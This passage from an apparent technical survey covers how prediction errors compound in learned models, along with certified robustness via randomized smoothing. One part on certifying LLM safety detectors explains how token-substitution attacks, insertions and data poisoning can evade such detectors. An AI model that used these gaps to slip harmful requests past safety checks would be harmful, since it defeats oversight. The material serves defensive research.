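The bound can't be improved without further assumptions. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) shows that the error reaches the bound when the process is linear, $f(x) = Lx$, and the predictor is $\hat f(x) = Lx + \varepsilon$. If $L = 1.1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and both start at zero, the true process stays at zero while the predictor reaches 1,378 after 100 steps.

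In that example, all the one-step errors have the same sign. If each were independently $+0.01$ or $-0.01$ with equal probability, the root-mean-square error after 100 steps of the linear process with $L = 1$ would be 0.1 instead of 1. With $L = 1.1$ it would still be about 301, because the earliest errors have grown too large for the later ones to cancel.

### Errors on predicted states or on true ones

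The recursion above needs the predictor's error at $\hat x_t$, a state that the predictor generated and that may never occur in the data. It also needs the Lipschitz constant of the true process, which is usually unknown. Asadi, Misra and Littman derive another version by splitting the error at $\hat f(x_t)$, the prediction from the true state:

$$e_{t+1} \le |\hat f(\hat x_t) - \hat f(x_t)| + |\hat f(x_t) - f(x_t)| \le \hat L e_t + g_t.$$

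Here $\hat L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the learned model, and $g_t$ is its one-step error at the true state, which is the error that teacher forcing measures. Anyone who has the network's weights can bound $\hat L$ without knowing the true process, because a network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. However, this product is often a large overestimate.

Asadi and colleagues assume a one-step error bound that holds for every state, but this recursion also works with averages. Because $\hat L$ is a fixed number, taking expectations on both sides and summing gives

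$$\mathbb{E}[e_H] \le \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \hat L^{\,H-1-t}\,\mathbb{E}[g_t] \le \bar\varepsilon \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \hat L^{\,k},$$

provided that the expected one-step error on true states is at most $\bar\varepsilon$ at every time step. Suppose a model is exact on 99% of true states and off by 1 on the rest, so that $\bar\varepsilon = 0.01$. If $\hat L = 0.9$, the expected trajectory error stays below 0.1 at every horizon. The uniform version would have to use $\varepsilon = 1$, and its bound would approach 10.

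The guarantee is thus distributional in the one-step error and worst-case in the model's sensitivity. A small average error alone doesn't keep later errors small, even for the most stable process possible. If the true process returns to 0 from every state, then $L = 0$ and all the data are at 0. A model with $\hat f(0) = 0.01$ and $\hat f(0.01) = 100$ has an average one-step error of 0.01 on the data, yet its second prediction is off by 100. No amount of data from this process would reveal the problem, but the learned model's constant does, since it is at least 9,999.

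Fan and Ramadge (2020), in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, use the same combination to bound reward instead of trajectory error. Their learner fits a model of its environment and uses it to estimate how much reward a policy would collect. A reward $k$ steps ahead has weight $\gamma^k$, for a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. Let $\bar\varepsilon$ be the average distance between the predicted and the true next state on the real data. Let $\eta$ bound how strongly a change in the present state changes the model's next state, both directly and through the policy's choice of action. If the dynamics are deterministic, the reward and the policy are Lipschitz, and $\gamma\eta < 1$, the real and predicted rewards differ by at most a constant times

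$$\frac{\gamma\,\bar\varepsilon}{(1 - \gamma)(1 - \gamma\eta)}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, the bound on the error in discounted return stays finite at $\eta = 1.1$, because their product, 0.99, is less than 1. The trajectory error may still grow without limit, but the discount reduces the weight of distant rewards faster than the error grows.

Without the condition $\gamma\eta < 1$, Fan and Ramadge obtain a bound in only one direction, and only for models whose sensitivity to the state is very slightly above 1. This bound limits how far the real reward can exceed the predicted reward, but the model may still overestimate the reward badly. Overestimates are the more harmful error because a planner searches for actions with high predicted reward. Short rollouts from recorded states restore the two-sided bound because they have a smaller effective discount factor.

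Forcing $\hat L$ below 1 during training can increase the one-step error, so the smaller constant doesn't guarantee a good bound. For example, if the true process is $f(x) = 1.1x$, a model with slope 0.9 through zero is off by $0.2|x|$, which exceeds 0.01 when $|x|$ exceeds 0.05. Asadi and colleagues observed this kind of trade-off on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum. They limited the size of the network's weights, trained a policy inside the learned model, and ran the policy in the original task. An intermediate limit gave the best policies on both tasks.

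### Contraction and incremental stability

A map is a contraction if its Lipschitz constant is below 1, so that each application brings any two states closer together. Old errors then fade, and the total stays below $\varepsilon/(1 - L)$ at every horizon. But the constant depends on how one measures distance. Consider the linear map

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues are both 0.9. Repeated application eventually shrinks every vector, yet a single application can stretch one by a factor of 1.53 in ordinary Euclidean distance. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the recursion gives a bound above $10^{16}$ after 100 steps. If the second coordinate counts 20 times as much in the distance, the constant drops to 0.93. One-step errors can then be up to 20 times larger in the new units, but the bound is about 2.7 for all horizons.

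Control theorists use a broader condition, incremental input-to-state stability, which allows temporary growth. Let two copies of a system start at $x_0$ and $x'_0$ and receive disturbances $w_t$ and $w'_t$. The system is incrementally input-to-state stable if there are functions $\beta$ and $\kappa$ such that always

$$|x_t - x'_t| \le \beta(|x_0 - x'_0|, t) + \kappa\big(\max_{k<t} |w_k - w'_k|\big),$$

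where $\beta$ shrinks to zero as $t$ grows, and $\kappa$ rises continuously from $\kappa(0) = 0$. A difference in starting points is eventually forgotten, and small disturbances have only small effects. A rollout of $\hat f$ is a trajectory of the true system with the predictor's one-step errors as disturbances, so its error is at most $\kappa(\varepsilon)$ at every horizon if the start is correct. For a contraction with additive disturbances, one can take $\beta(r, t) = L^t r$ and $\kappa(\varepsilon) = \varepsilon/(1 - L)$.

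This argument again requires one-step errors to be small on predicted states. A stable physical system does not by itself keep errors from compounding when a policy is learned by imitation, because the policy's actions become part of the dynamics. Lower bounds for continuous imitation show how large these errors can become.

Measurements on linear systems roughly follow the theory. Lambert and colleagues trained neural networks to predict three-dimensional linear systems whose eigenvalues were all set to the same value. For stable systems, the rollout error soon levelled off. This error rose quickly as the eigenvalue approached 1, and beyond 1 it became too large to plot. Eigenvalues below 0.25 all gave similar errors, and $1/(1 - L)$ likewise changes only from 1 to 1.33 over that range. The plateau comes partly from noise that no model could predict, because the experimenters redrew the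 effect of the actions at random for every trajectory. Setting the actions to zero reduced the error about a hundredfold.

### Why interval bounds lose precision

The recursion describes the worst system with a given constant, so analyzing the particular model might give a tighter bound. Interval methods do this by keeping a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate. At each step, they compute a box that contains every output the model can produce from the current box. These boxes are always valid, but within a few steps they can become too large to be useful.

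Suppose a predictor rotates a point in the plane by 45 degrees at each step, and the starting point can lie anywhere in an upright square that extends 1 unit from the origin in each coordinate. After one step, the possible points form a tilted square whose corners are $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ units from the origin, so the smallest upright box around it extends 1.41 units. The method then rotates this whole box instead of the tilted square, and the box includes corners that no real trajectory can reach, so the next box extends 2 units. After eight steps, a full turn, every point is back where it started, but the box extends 16 units. After 100 steps, it extends about $10^{15}$ units.

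Verification researchers call this the wrapping effect. Smaller rotations don't prevent it. A step of $\theta$ multiplies the width by $|\cos\theta| + |\sin\theta|$. For one degree this factor is only 1.017, but a full turn takes 360 steps and multiplies the width by about 480. Contraction in the ordinary sense doesn't prevent it either. If the predictor also multiplies every vector by 0.9, all trajectories converge to the origin, but the boxes for 45-degree steps still grow by 27% at each step.

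The boxes grow because separate intervals for each coordinate don't capture how the coordinates depend on each other. A rotation has Lipschitz constant 1 in Euclidean distance, but boxes correspond to a different distance, the largest change in any coordinate, in which a 45-degree rotation has constant 1.41. The interval calculation is therefore the same recursion with an unfavourable choice of distance. Verifiers can instead use shapes that rotate with the set, such as ellipsoids, or track linear relations between coordinates. Both methods are exact for rotations, but nonlinear steps still require approximation, and the number of relations to store can grow with the horizon.

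### Chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, changing how distance is measured or improving the model cannot stop errors from growing, because nearby trajectories separate exponentially on average, at a rate called the Lyapunov exponent. The actual error stops growing once it is about as large as the region in which the system moves, but the Lipschitz bound keeps rising. A long-run forecast may still get the statistics right, such as how often each temperature occurs.

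A simple example is the map that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and keeps the fractional part. If two points start a millionth apart, the distance between them doubles at each step, and after 20 steps the position of one is almost no help in predicting the other. If we instead start with a distribution that leans to the right, with density $1 + c(2x - 1)$, one step turns it into $1 + \tfrac{c}{2}(2x - 1)$. The lean and any error in it halve at each step, and after 20 steps each is less than a millionth of its original size.

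Louw and Ortega (2025), in *Learning the climate of dynamical systems with state-space systems*, prove a general result of this type. Their models, which include recurrent neural networks, keep an internal state that summarises the past. They start from a sufficiently regular distribution of initial states and compare its true evolution with its evolution under the learned model. The two distributions remain close at arbitrarily long horizons if three conditions hold:

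- The true system is structurally stable, meaning that small changes to its map leave the trajectories the same apart from a continuous change of coordinates.
- It has a mixing or an attracting distribution, to which suitable starting distributions converge.
- The learned map is close to the true one in its first derivatives as well as its values.

The long-run distribution then acts like the fixed point of a contraction, even though the map expands distances between individual states. Under weaker assumptions about that distribution, Louw and Ortega obtain a similar bound only for averages over time. If no such distribution exists, their bound grows exponentially, as it does for single trajectories.

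Structural stability is hard to verify for a real system, and ordinary training loss doesn't measure errors in the derivatives. Louw and Ortega recall a 2017 experiment in which two models of a chaotic system both made good short-term forecasts and later diverged from the true trajectory. One then produced a series unlike the training data, while the other's output still looked as if it came from the same system. The theorem also covers only deterministic systems and guarantees nothing about the state on a particular day.

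### Predicting several steps directly

Errors compound only when a predictor takes its own outputs as input, so one way to avoid compounding is to train a separate predictor for each future step, using the real history as input. We can then measure the average error at step $H$ directly on held-out data, without a Lipschitz constant, but we have a larger model to fit. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this trade-off for stable linear systems with Gaussian noise.

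If the predictor observes the full state, rollout has lower error than the direct forecast. The excess error of both methods falls in proportion to $1/N$ for $N$ data points, but rollout has the smaller constant because it has fewer parameters to estimate and uses the fact that the same rule applies at every step. By their formulas, for a system that multiplies a single number by $a$ and adds noise at each step, the squared estimation error of the direct forecast at step 5 is about 23 times that of rollout when $a = 0.5$, and 1.3 times when $a = 0.9$.

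The ranking of rollout and direct prediction reverses under misspecification, when no model in the class matches the process that produced the data. Somalwar and colleagues study predictors that receive only the latest reading of a system with hidden parts. Even with unlimited data, direct prediction then has no more error than rollout, and sometimes much less. In one of their examples, the system uses the matrix $A$ from above, with noise, and the predictor receives only a noisy reading of the first coordinate. The best one-step rule multiplies the reading by 0.99, so a 20-step rollout multiplies it by about 0.80. The best direct rule for 20 steps multiplies it by 0.37. The one-step model is as good as one reading allows, but the unobserved second coordinate makes the true decay faster than repeated one-step predictions suggest.

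A compromise is to keep a single one-step model but train it on the error of its whole rollout. Somalwar and colleagues prove that this method ranks between the others in both settings, though it may tie with one of them. Direct prediction is therefore safer when the latest observation omits something important, but it is less accurate than rollout when the predictor sees the full state.

### Correcting a forecast without new observations

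Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, keep rollout but try to stabilise it with a form of feedback. They use a pretrained language model with frozen weights to forecast numerical series in short segments called patches. A small additional network estimates the error of each new patch, and they add this estimate to the patch before feeding it back into the language model to forecast the next one.

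Their analysis assumes that small errors evolve approximately as $\Delta_{t+1} = A_t\Delta_t + \xi_t$, where $A_t$ is the local sensitivity and $\xi_t$ is a new error of size at most $\varepsilon$. If the method could add the exact current error $\Delta_t$ to the next prediction, the recursion would become

$$\Delta_{t+1} = (A_t - I)\Delta_t + \xi_t.$$

When the norm of $A_t - I$ is at most some $q < 1$, the bound on the corrected error approaches $\varepsilon/(1 - q)$. For a single number with $A_t = 1.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is about 0.011, compared with 1,378 after 100 uncorrected steps. The correction can also raise the bound. With $A_t = 0.2$ and the same $\varepsilon$, the bound approaches 0.0125 without correction and 0.05 with it.

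In practice, a forecaster has to estimate $\Delta_t$. If its estimate is off by at most $\nu$, the long-run bound becomes $(\varepsilon + \nu)/(1 - q)$. The bound depends mainly on this assumption, because a forecaster that could estimate its current error to within $\nu$ could immediately correct its current forecast to within $\nu$. The estimator uses the differences between recent patches and the language model's predictions of them. Early in a forecast, many of those patches are real observations. Later they are corrected predictions, and the differences largely repeat the estimator's own earlier corrections. The estimator can be trained to correct forecasts that usually run too low, but it can't detect an unexpected event. To handle one, the system would need a reset from outside observations.

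Zhang and colleagues present the result as a local analysis that motivates their design, not as a guarantee for the full system. They also penalise high sensitivity during training, but only in the output layer and for sampled perturbations, so the penalty certifies neither $q$ nor a Lipschitz constant for the whole loop.

The method had the lowest average squared error on all seven benchmark datasets, 1% to 6% below the next-best method. Correcting the forecast only after generating all of it worked less well at every horizon, which supports putting the correction inside the loop. Adding feedback to the same language model reduced squared error on electricity transformer readings by 4% for forecasts of 96 time points and 5% for 720. The reductions were 18% and 15% on electricity consumption, and 5% at both horizons on weather data. If the correction were stopping exponential growth, its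 benefit should increase sharply with the horizon, but it did not. Even without the correction, squared error rose only 1.15- to 2.2-fold as the horizon grew 7.5-fold, so these benchmarks barely test the case in which the uncorrected bound grows exponentially.

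## Certificates for text and for an attacker who acts at every step

The Lipschitz recursion needs a constant for the model, and the constants we can compute for a large network are usually too large to give a useful guarantee. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by replacing the model with its average output over random perturbations of the input. This average can change only slowly as the input changes, whatever the network.

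### Averaging over noise

Let $f(z)$ be 1 if a classifier gives the answer we care about on input $z$, and 0 if it gives the other answer. The smoothed score is

$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x + \delta)], \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

the share of noisy copies of $x$ that get the answer 1. The smoothed classifier gives whichever answer wins the majority.

Suppose that $g(x) = p$ and that an attacker moves $x$ to a point $x'$ at distance $d$. Noisy copies of $x'$ form the same Gaussian cloud with a shifted centre, and the two clouds overlap. To bound $g(x')$ without analysing $f$, we look for the worst function that has the value $p$ at $x$. This function puts its 1s on the points that are most typical of the first cloud relative to the second, until they add up to probability $p$. For Gaussian noise those points fill one side of a flat boundary, and their probability under the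 shifted cloud gives

$$g(x') \ge \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The argument is an application of the Neyman-Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing. The right-hand side stays above one half as long as $d$ is less than the certified radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64. This Gaussian certificate comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

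A cruder argument, which subtracts the total variation distance between the two clouds from $p$, gives a radius of only 0.52 in the same example. The formula also implies that $\Phi^{-1}(g(x))$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$, however steep the original network is.

More noise doesn't always increase the radius. If doubling $\sigma$ to 1 lowers $p$ to 0.7, the radius falls to 0.52. In practice we estimate $p$ by running the model on many noisy copies of the input, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. It applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original one.

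### Counting substituted tokens

Randomized smoothing doesn't require Gaussian noise, which makes no sense for words. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives a general form of the guarantee for any yes-or-no function and other kinds of noise. For text, the noise can mask tokens or replace them at random, and the distance between two prompts of equal length is the number of positions where they differ.

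In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) certify safety detectors, models that label a user's request as safe or unsafe, in this way. They also report that most of the deterministic defences they tested had almost no worst-case robustness.

Masking is the easiest case to work out. Suppose the noise masks each token independently with probability $\beta$, and the attacker has replaced $d$ tokens. A noisy copy could have come from either prompt only if the noise masked all $d$ of those positions, which happens with probability $\beta^d$. In the worst case the detector succeeds on all the other copies first, and those copies never occur for the altered prompt. Hence

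$$g(x') \ge p - (1 - \beta^d).$$

With $\beta = 0.25$, even a detector that flags every noisy copy of the original prompt has a guaranteed score of only 0.25 after one substitution and 0.06 after two. A majority vote would therefore have a radius of zero. Images are much easier to certify because two Gaussian clouds overlap heavily when their centres are close, so any $p$ above 0.5 gives a positive radius.

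Chen and colleagues get useful radii by lowering the threshold. Their smoothed detector treats a request as harmful if its score is at least $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$, or about one flagged copy in 22,000. They chose this value by running the detector on 100,000 noisy copies of each prompt in a harmless set. If it flags none of a prompt's copies, its true flagging rate on that prompt is below the threshold with 99% confidence. They don't claim this rules out false alarms on other harmless prompts.

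Their two main results use 50 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and noise that replaces tokens with random ones. A separate language model repairs the noisy text before it is passed to the detector.

| | Whole prompt | After a fixed prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B |
| Chance of replacing each noised token | 10% | 25% |
| Tokens the attacker may substitute | any | any after the first ten, including added padding |
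| Average certified radius | 2.02 substitutions | 6.41 substitutions |

The difference comes mostly from the setting. With the same Llama-3-8B detector and the same 25% noise, the average radius is 1.06 for substitutions anywhere in the prompt. If the noise leaves the first ten tokens unchanged, the detector can usually still recognise the request. If the noise replaces every token after those ten, the radius becomes infinite because nothing the attacker can change affects the detector's output. However, the detector then misses a request that becomes harmful only in its second half.

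Both results depend on the low threshold. Chen and colleagues looked more closely at six combinations of detector and noise, all with 10% noise, and found an average radius of about 1.6. Raising the threshold to 0.01 reduced the average below 1, and raising it to 0.1 reduced it to zero. A better detector could increase the radius only up to a limit. With 25% masking and the million samples per prompt they used, that limit is 7, the radius of a detector that flags every copy. Llama-3-8B already averaged 6.57 after the fixed prefix. Computing all the certificates took about two weeks on eight GPUs.

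A larger radius isn't always desirable, since changing a few words can make a harmful request harmless. Chen and colleagues judged by hand how many tokens carry the harmful meaning of each request, and estimated that on average the meaning survives any 2.12 substitutions. By that standard, 2.02 is close to the largest desirable radius for short requests. When they repeated each request five times to make it longer, the estimate rose to 14.60 but the radius for Llama-3-8B rose only to 6.62.

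The certificates don't cover insertions or deletions. Inserting one word near the start of a prompt shifts every later token, which can count as dozens of substitutions.

### From one decision to a long answer

A certificate for a detector covers one yes-or-no decision about a prompt, not the answer a language model writes once the detector has let the prompt through. For example, someone who edits a figure in a document may cause the model to give a wrong and dangerous answer to an innocent question, even though the detector correctly classified the question as harmless.

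In principle, smoothing applies to the answer as well. Let $f(z)$ be 1 if the model's complete answer to the noisy prompt $z$ passes some test, and 0 otherwise. Each token's effect on later tokens is already included in $f$, so the bound has no term for the answer's length. Length affects the bound only through $p$, which may be low for a long answer even without an attack.

The guarantee is small. After two substitutions with 25% masking, the bound is at most 0.06. That is enough for a detector with a threshold of $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$, but for an answer, it still allows 94% of the outputs to be harmful. Chen and colleagues describe this option and set it aside as impractical without further assumptions about the network. Their bound is already the best possible for anyone who knows only $p$.

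One can instead certify each next token in turn. Suppose the model always emits its top-ranked token, and a certificate proves that no allowed attack changes the first one. The second token then has the same history as it would without an attack, so a certificate computed for that history applies to it, and so on along the sequence. The argument stops at the first token without a certificate, because an attack may change that token, and the certificates for later tokens hold only for the original history. The radius for a whole answer is therefore the smallest radius of any token in it, and adding tokens can reduce it but not increase it.

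Few certificates cover generated sequences. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) present one in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, but it applies to attackers who tamper with the training data rather than the prompt. They know of little earlier work on the problem, and cite a 2024 method that protects answers against corrupted retrieved documents.

The method splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every token, so changing one training example affects only one model. Suppose 100 models vote, with 70 votes for "Add", 20 for "Pipette" and the rest spread across other tokens. An attacker must change the votes of at least 25 models to change the winner, and at least 35 to make a particular token with no votes win.

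Ghitu and Wicker base two guarantees on this difference. Stability means that no output token changes, while validity means that the attacker cannot produce an output from a specified harmful set. Stability is often stricter than necessary, since an answer that opens with "To" instead of "You" may be just as good.

Stability and validity certificates also behave in opposite ways as the sequence gets longer. To produce a particular harmful sentence, an attacker has to win the vote at every token, so the sentence is out of reach if even one token is. Its radius is at least the largest radius among its tokens, each computed with the earlier part of the harmful sentence as history. The reported results fit this pattern. In a model trained on human preferences, the stability certificates reached 8 tokens. For validity, over 90% of the certificates held against nine changed training examples at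 lengths of more than 20 tokens. The method also certified an agent's tool calls against an attacker who could change up to 0.5% of the data. Running every model at every token makes generation slow, and Ghitu and Wicker leave that problem open. A validity certificate also protects only against the harmful outputs that someone has listed.

### An attacker who adapts

In the attacks so far, the attacker makes all changes before the model starts. An agent acting in a changing environment receives a new observation at each step, and an attacker may be able to alter every one. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) certifies an agent against such an attacker.

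At step $t$ the attacker adds a perturbation $\epsilon_t$ to the agent's observation. The choice may depend on everything that has happened so far, including the agent's past actions and the noise in its past observations. The only limit is a budget $B$ for the whole episode:

$$\sqrt{|\epsilon_1|^2 + |\epsilon_2|^2 + \dots + |\epsilon_H|^2} \le B.$$

The attacker can use its whole budget at one critical moment or spread it across steps. The agent defends itself by adding fresh Gaussian noise of scale $\sigma$ to each observation before choosing an action.

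The ordinary certificate doesn't apply to an adaptive attacker, because it requires the noisy inputs under attack to follow the original Gaussian distribution, shifted by a fixed amount. If the noise at step 1 pushes the agent towards a mistake, the attacker can see the resulting action and perturb the input more at step 2. The second shift then depends on the first noise, so the two noisy observations are no longer jointly Gaussian.

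Kumar and colleagues prove that the same formula holds anyway. For any event that has probability at least $p$ without an attack, such as winning a game, the probability under attack is at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big).$$

The attacker gains nothing by randomising. In the worst case, an adaptive attack is no more damaging than one that spends the whole budget on a single coordinate of the first observation. An agent that wins 90% of its games therefore still wins at least 61% under attack when $B = \sigma$. The bound is tight, since a simple one-step game attains it.

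The formula contains neither the horizon nor a Lipschitz constant of the environment. KL divergence gives some intuition for why. The noise at step $t$ is independent of everything the attacker knew when choosing $\epsilon_t$, so that step adds $|\epsilon_t|^2/2\sigma^2$ to the KL between attacked and unattacked episodes. These terms sum to at most $B^2/2\sigma^2$ over the episode. The environment may greatly amplify a small difference, but it cannot make attacked and unattacked episodes easier to tell apart than the noisy observations already do.

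To certify expected total reward, Kumar and colleagues apply the theorem to one reward level at a time. If the total reward $R$ lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[R \text{ under attack}] \ge \int_0^{R_{\max}} \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(P(R > u)) - B/\sigma\big)\,du,$$

where $P$ refers to episodes without an attack. Suppose an agent always scores 0, 100 or 200, reaches 100 with probability 0.99 and reaches 200 with probability 0.9. Its average is 189, and with $B = \sigma$ the certified average is about 152.

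They estimated the reward distribution from 10,000 episodes on each of four simulated tasks. In balancing a pole on a cart and in a single round of the video game Pong (around 100 steps), the certified average reward was higher than an undefended agent's measured average under a practical attack. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later reported tighter bounds for larger budgets, most clearly on the video game Freeway, and extended certification to attackers who alter the agent's actions.

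The method failed on a full game of Pong, which ends when one side has scored 21 goals. The theorem must hold even in an environment where one early perturbation ruins all future rewards, so the certificate cannot make use of the fact that each round of Pong starts almost afresh and a mistake loses at most about one goal.

### A budget for each step or for the whole episode

Earlier certificates for agents usually limited the perturbation at each step and proved that the agent's action stayed the same. If this holds in every state the agent can reach, the actions never change and the attacker can't reduce the total reward over any horizon. But one uncertified step invalidates the argument, as it does with tokens. Kumar and colleagues point out that requiring every action to stay the same is wasteful in Pong, where the paddle's movements hardly matter while the ball is travelling away. Their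 certificate lets some actions change as long as the total reward stays high enough.

A budget for the whole episode has a cost of its own. An attacker who can add a perturbation of size $b$ at every step has a total of $b\sqrt{H}$ after $H$ steps, and the episode budget must be at least that large to cover the attack. With $p = 0.9$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $b = 0.05$, the guaranteed chance of success falls as follows:

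| Steps | Total perturbation | Guaranteed probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 1.58 | 0.03 |

The table assumes the unattacked agent succeeds 90% of the time at every horizon, which is generous for long tasks. The noise would have to grow in proportion to $\sqrt{H}$ to keep the guarantee constant, and eventually the agent could no longer make out its observations.

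The appropriate budget depends on the attacker's access. An attacker who controls a camera feed can alter every frame, so the total perturbation grows with the length of the episode. If the attacker can interfere only briefly, the total is fixed, and a uniform per-step limit would have to be large enough for the step with the largest perturbation.

### Treating prediction errors as an attack

Kumar and colleagues prove their theorem for any two systems that respond to each other in turn, so it also applies to a predictor's own errors. Suppose the temperature example has Gaussian noise $\delta_t$ of scale $\sigma$ at every step, so that the true process is $x_{t+1} = f(x_t) + \delta_t$. Simulating with the learned model $\hat f$ and the same kind of noise is equivalent to running the true process under an attack that adds $\hat f(x_t) - f(x_t)$ at each step. If the one-step error is at most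 $\varepsilon$ everywhere, the attack's $\ell_2$ norm over $H$ steps is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$. Any event with probability $p$ in the true process therefore has probability at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \varepsilon\sqrt{H}/\sigma)$ in the simulation.

For $L = 1.1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $H = 100$, the Lipschitz recursion gave an error bound of 1,378. With $\sigma = 0.1$, an event that has probability 0.9 in the true process has probability at least 0.61 in the simulation. Both bounds are correct. For the linear process $f(x) = 1.1x$, the noise alone gives the true value a standard deviation of about 3,000 after 100 steps, so an error of 1,378 in a single trajectory changes the distribution only moderately. As the noise shrinks towards zero, the probability guarantee disappears and only the bound on individual trajectories is left.

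## What small average error implies for a whole sequence

In its strictest form, the Lipschitz recursion needs an error bound for every input, but held-out data only provide a predictor's average error rate on histories from the true process. For tokens and other discrete choices, researchers have two main ways to turn this average into a guarantee for a whole rollout. The older bound grows with the square of the horizon, while the newer one need not grow with the horizon but holds only under conditions on the model class and the training data.

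### The quadratic bound

Let $\pi^*$ be a deterministic expert policy and $\hat\pi$ a learned policy that imitates it. Each step has a loss between 0 and 1, and $J(\pi)$ is a policy's expected total loss over $H$ steps. The learner's mistake rate $\varepsilon$ is the probability that it chooses differently from the expert, averaged over the $H$ steps of the expert's trajectories. Behaviour cloning trains $\hat\pi$ to make $\varepsilon$ small.

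Now run both policies from the same start, with the same chance events in the environment. They visit the same states until the learner first makes a different choice. The probability that it does so at some step is at most the sum of its mistake rates at all the steps, which is $H\varepsilon$. After that, the learner may be in states that the expert never visits, where $\varepsilon$ gives no information, so every remaining step may cost 1. A deviation therefore costs at most $H$, and

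$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + H\varepsilon \cdot H = J(\pi^*) + H^2\varepsilon.$$

The bound comes from *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010). With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $H = 100$, the learner deviates in at most 10% of rollouts and loses at most 100 in each, so its expected extra cost is at most 10 out of a possible 100. On the expert's trajectories, the same learner averages 0.1 mistakes per 100 steps. At $H = 1{,}000$ the bound is 1,000, the largest possible cost, so it no longer guarantees anything.

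A better proof cannot remove the square from the bound, because some learners do this badly. A process with three states, the start, the road and the ditch, shows this. At the start, the correct choice leads to the road, where the expert stays at no cost. The wrong choice costs 1 and leads to the ditch, where every later step also costs 1 and no action leads out. Suppose the learner makes the wrong choice at the start with probability 0.1 and never makes a mistake on the road. Over 100 steps of the expert's trajectory, its average mistake rate is 0.001. In a rollout it incurs a cost of 100 with probability 0.1, or 10 on average, which is exactly what the bound allows. The same arithmetic gives the cost in Ross and Bagnell's example, which Ross and colleagues state as $(1 - \varepsilon H)J(\pi^*) + H^2\varepsilon$, where the expert's own cost need not be zero.

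The total error still grows quadratically with sequence length if the mistakes are spread evenly over the steps. In the token example where the predictor can't recover from a mistake, an error rate of 0.001 gives about 4.9 wrong tokens out of 100 on average.

Ross and colleagues also cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen, in which a predictor with error rate $\varepsilon$ on correct histories makes an expected

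$$\frac{H}{2} - \frac{1 - (1 - 2\varepsilon)^{H+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

mistakes in a rollout of length $H$. A predictor that has to copy the previous bit, and flips it by accident with probability $\varepsilon$, gives exactly this formula. One flip makes every later bit wrong until another flip happens to undo it, so the return probability is also $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the predictor makes about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps and 284 in 1,000. With the correct previous bit as input at each step, it would make 0.1 and 1.

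If the process instead returns to the track with probability 0.5 at each token, the expected number of wrong tokens grows linearly, from about 0.2 in 100 steps to about 2 in 1,000. The mistake rate on correct histories is 0.001 in all these cases.

### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

How much errors compound depends on how well the expert can recover from a mistake. Suppose the learner makes one wrong choice and the expert makes all the later ones. Let $u$ be the largest extra cost this mistake can cause in any state the learner may reach. In the ditch example, $u = H$, because the expert can't get out either. In the token example with return probability 0.5, one wrong token leads to an average of two wrong tokens, including the first, so $u = 2$.

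Ross and colleagues prove that

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uH\varepsilon',$$

where $\varepsilon'$ is the learner's mistake rate on the states that the learner itself visits. To see why, consider a policy that follows the learner for $k$ steps and the expert afterwards. With $k = 0$ it is the expert, and with $k = H$ it is the learner. Raising $k$ by one changes a single choice, in a state that the learner has reached. The change matters only if the learner is wrong there, and it then costs at most $u$. Adding up the $H$ changes gives the bound, which is 0.2 for $u = 2$, $H = 100$ and $\varepsilon' = 0.001$.

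Behaviour cloning measures $\varepsilon$, which can be very different from $\varepsilon'$, as it is for the driver who has only seen the middle of the lane. To make $\varepsilon'$ small, Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It first trains a policy on the expert's trajectories, as behaviour cloning does. It then runs that policy, records the states the policy visits, and asks the expert for the right choice in each. It adds these answers to the dataset and trains a new policy on everything collected so far. After several such rounds, it returns the policy that does best in validation.

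The proof treats the rounds as a game of online learning, in which a learner chooses a policy and then suffers a loss that depends on the round. In DAgger, each policy's loss comes from the states that this policy visited. Retraining on all past data keeps the average loss over many rounds close to that of the best single policy in hindsight, provided the loss is strongly convex. If the average is low, at least one policy must have a low loss on its own states. For that policy, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uH$,

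$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uH\varepsilon_{\text{best}} + \text{a constant}.$$

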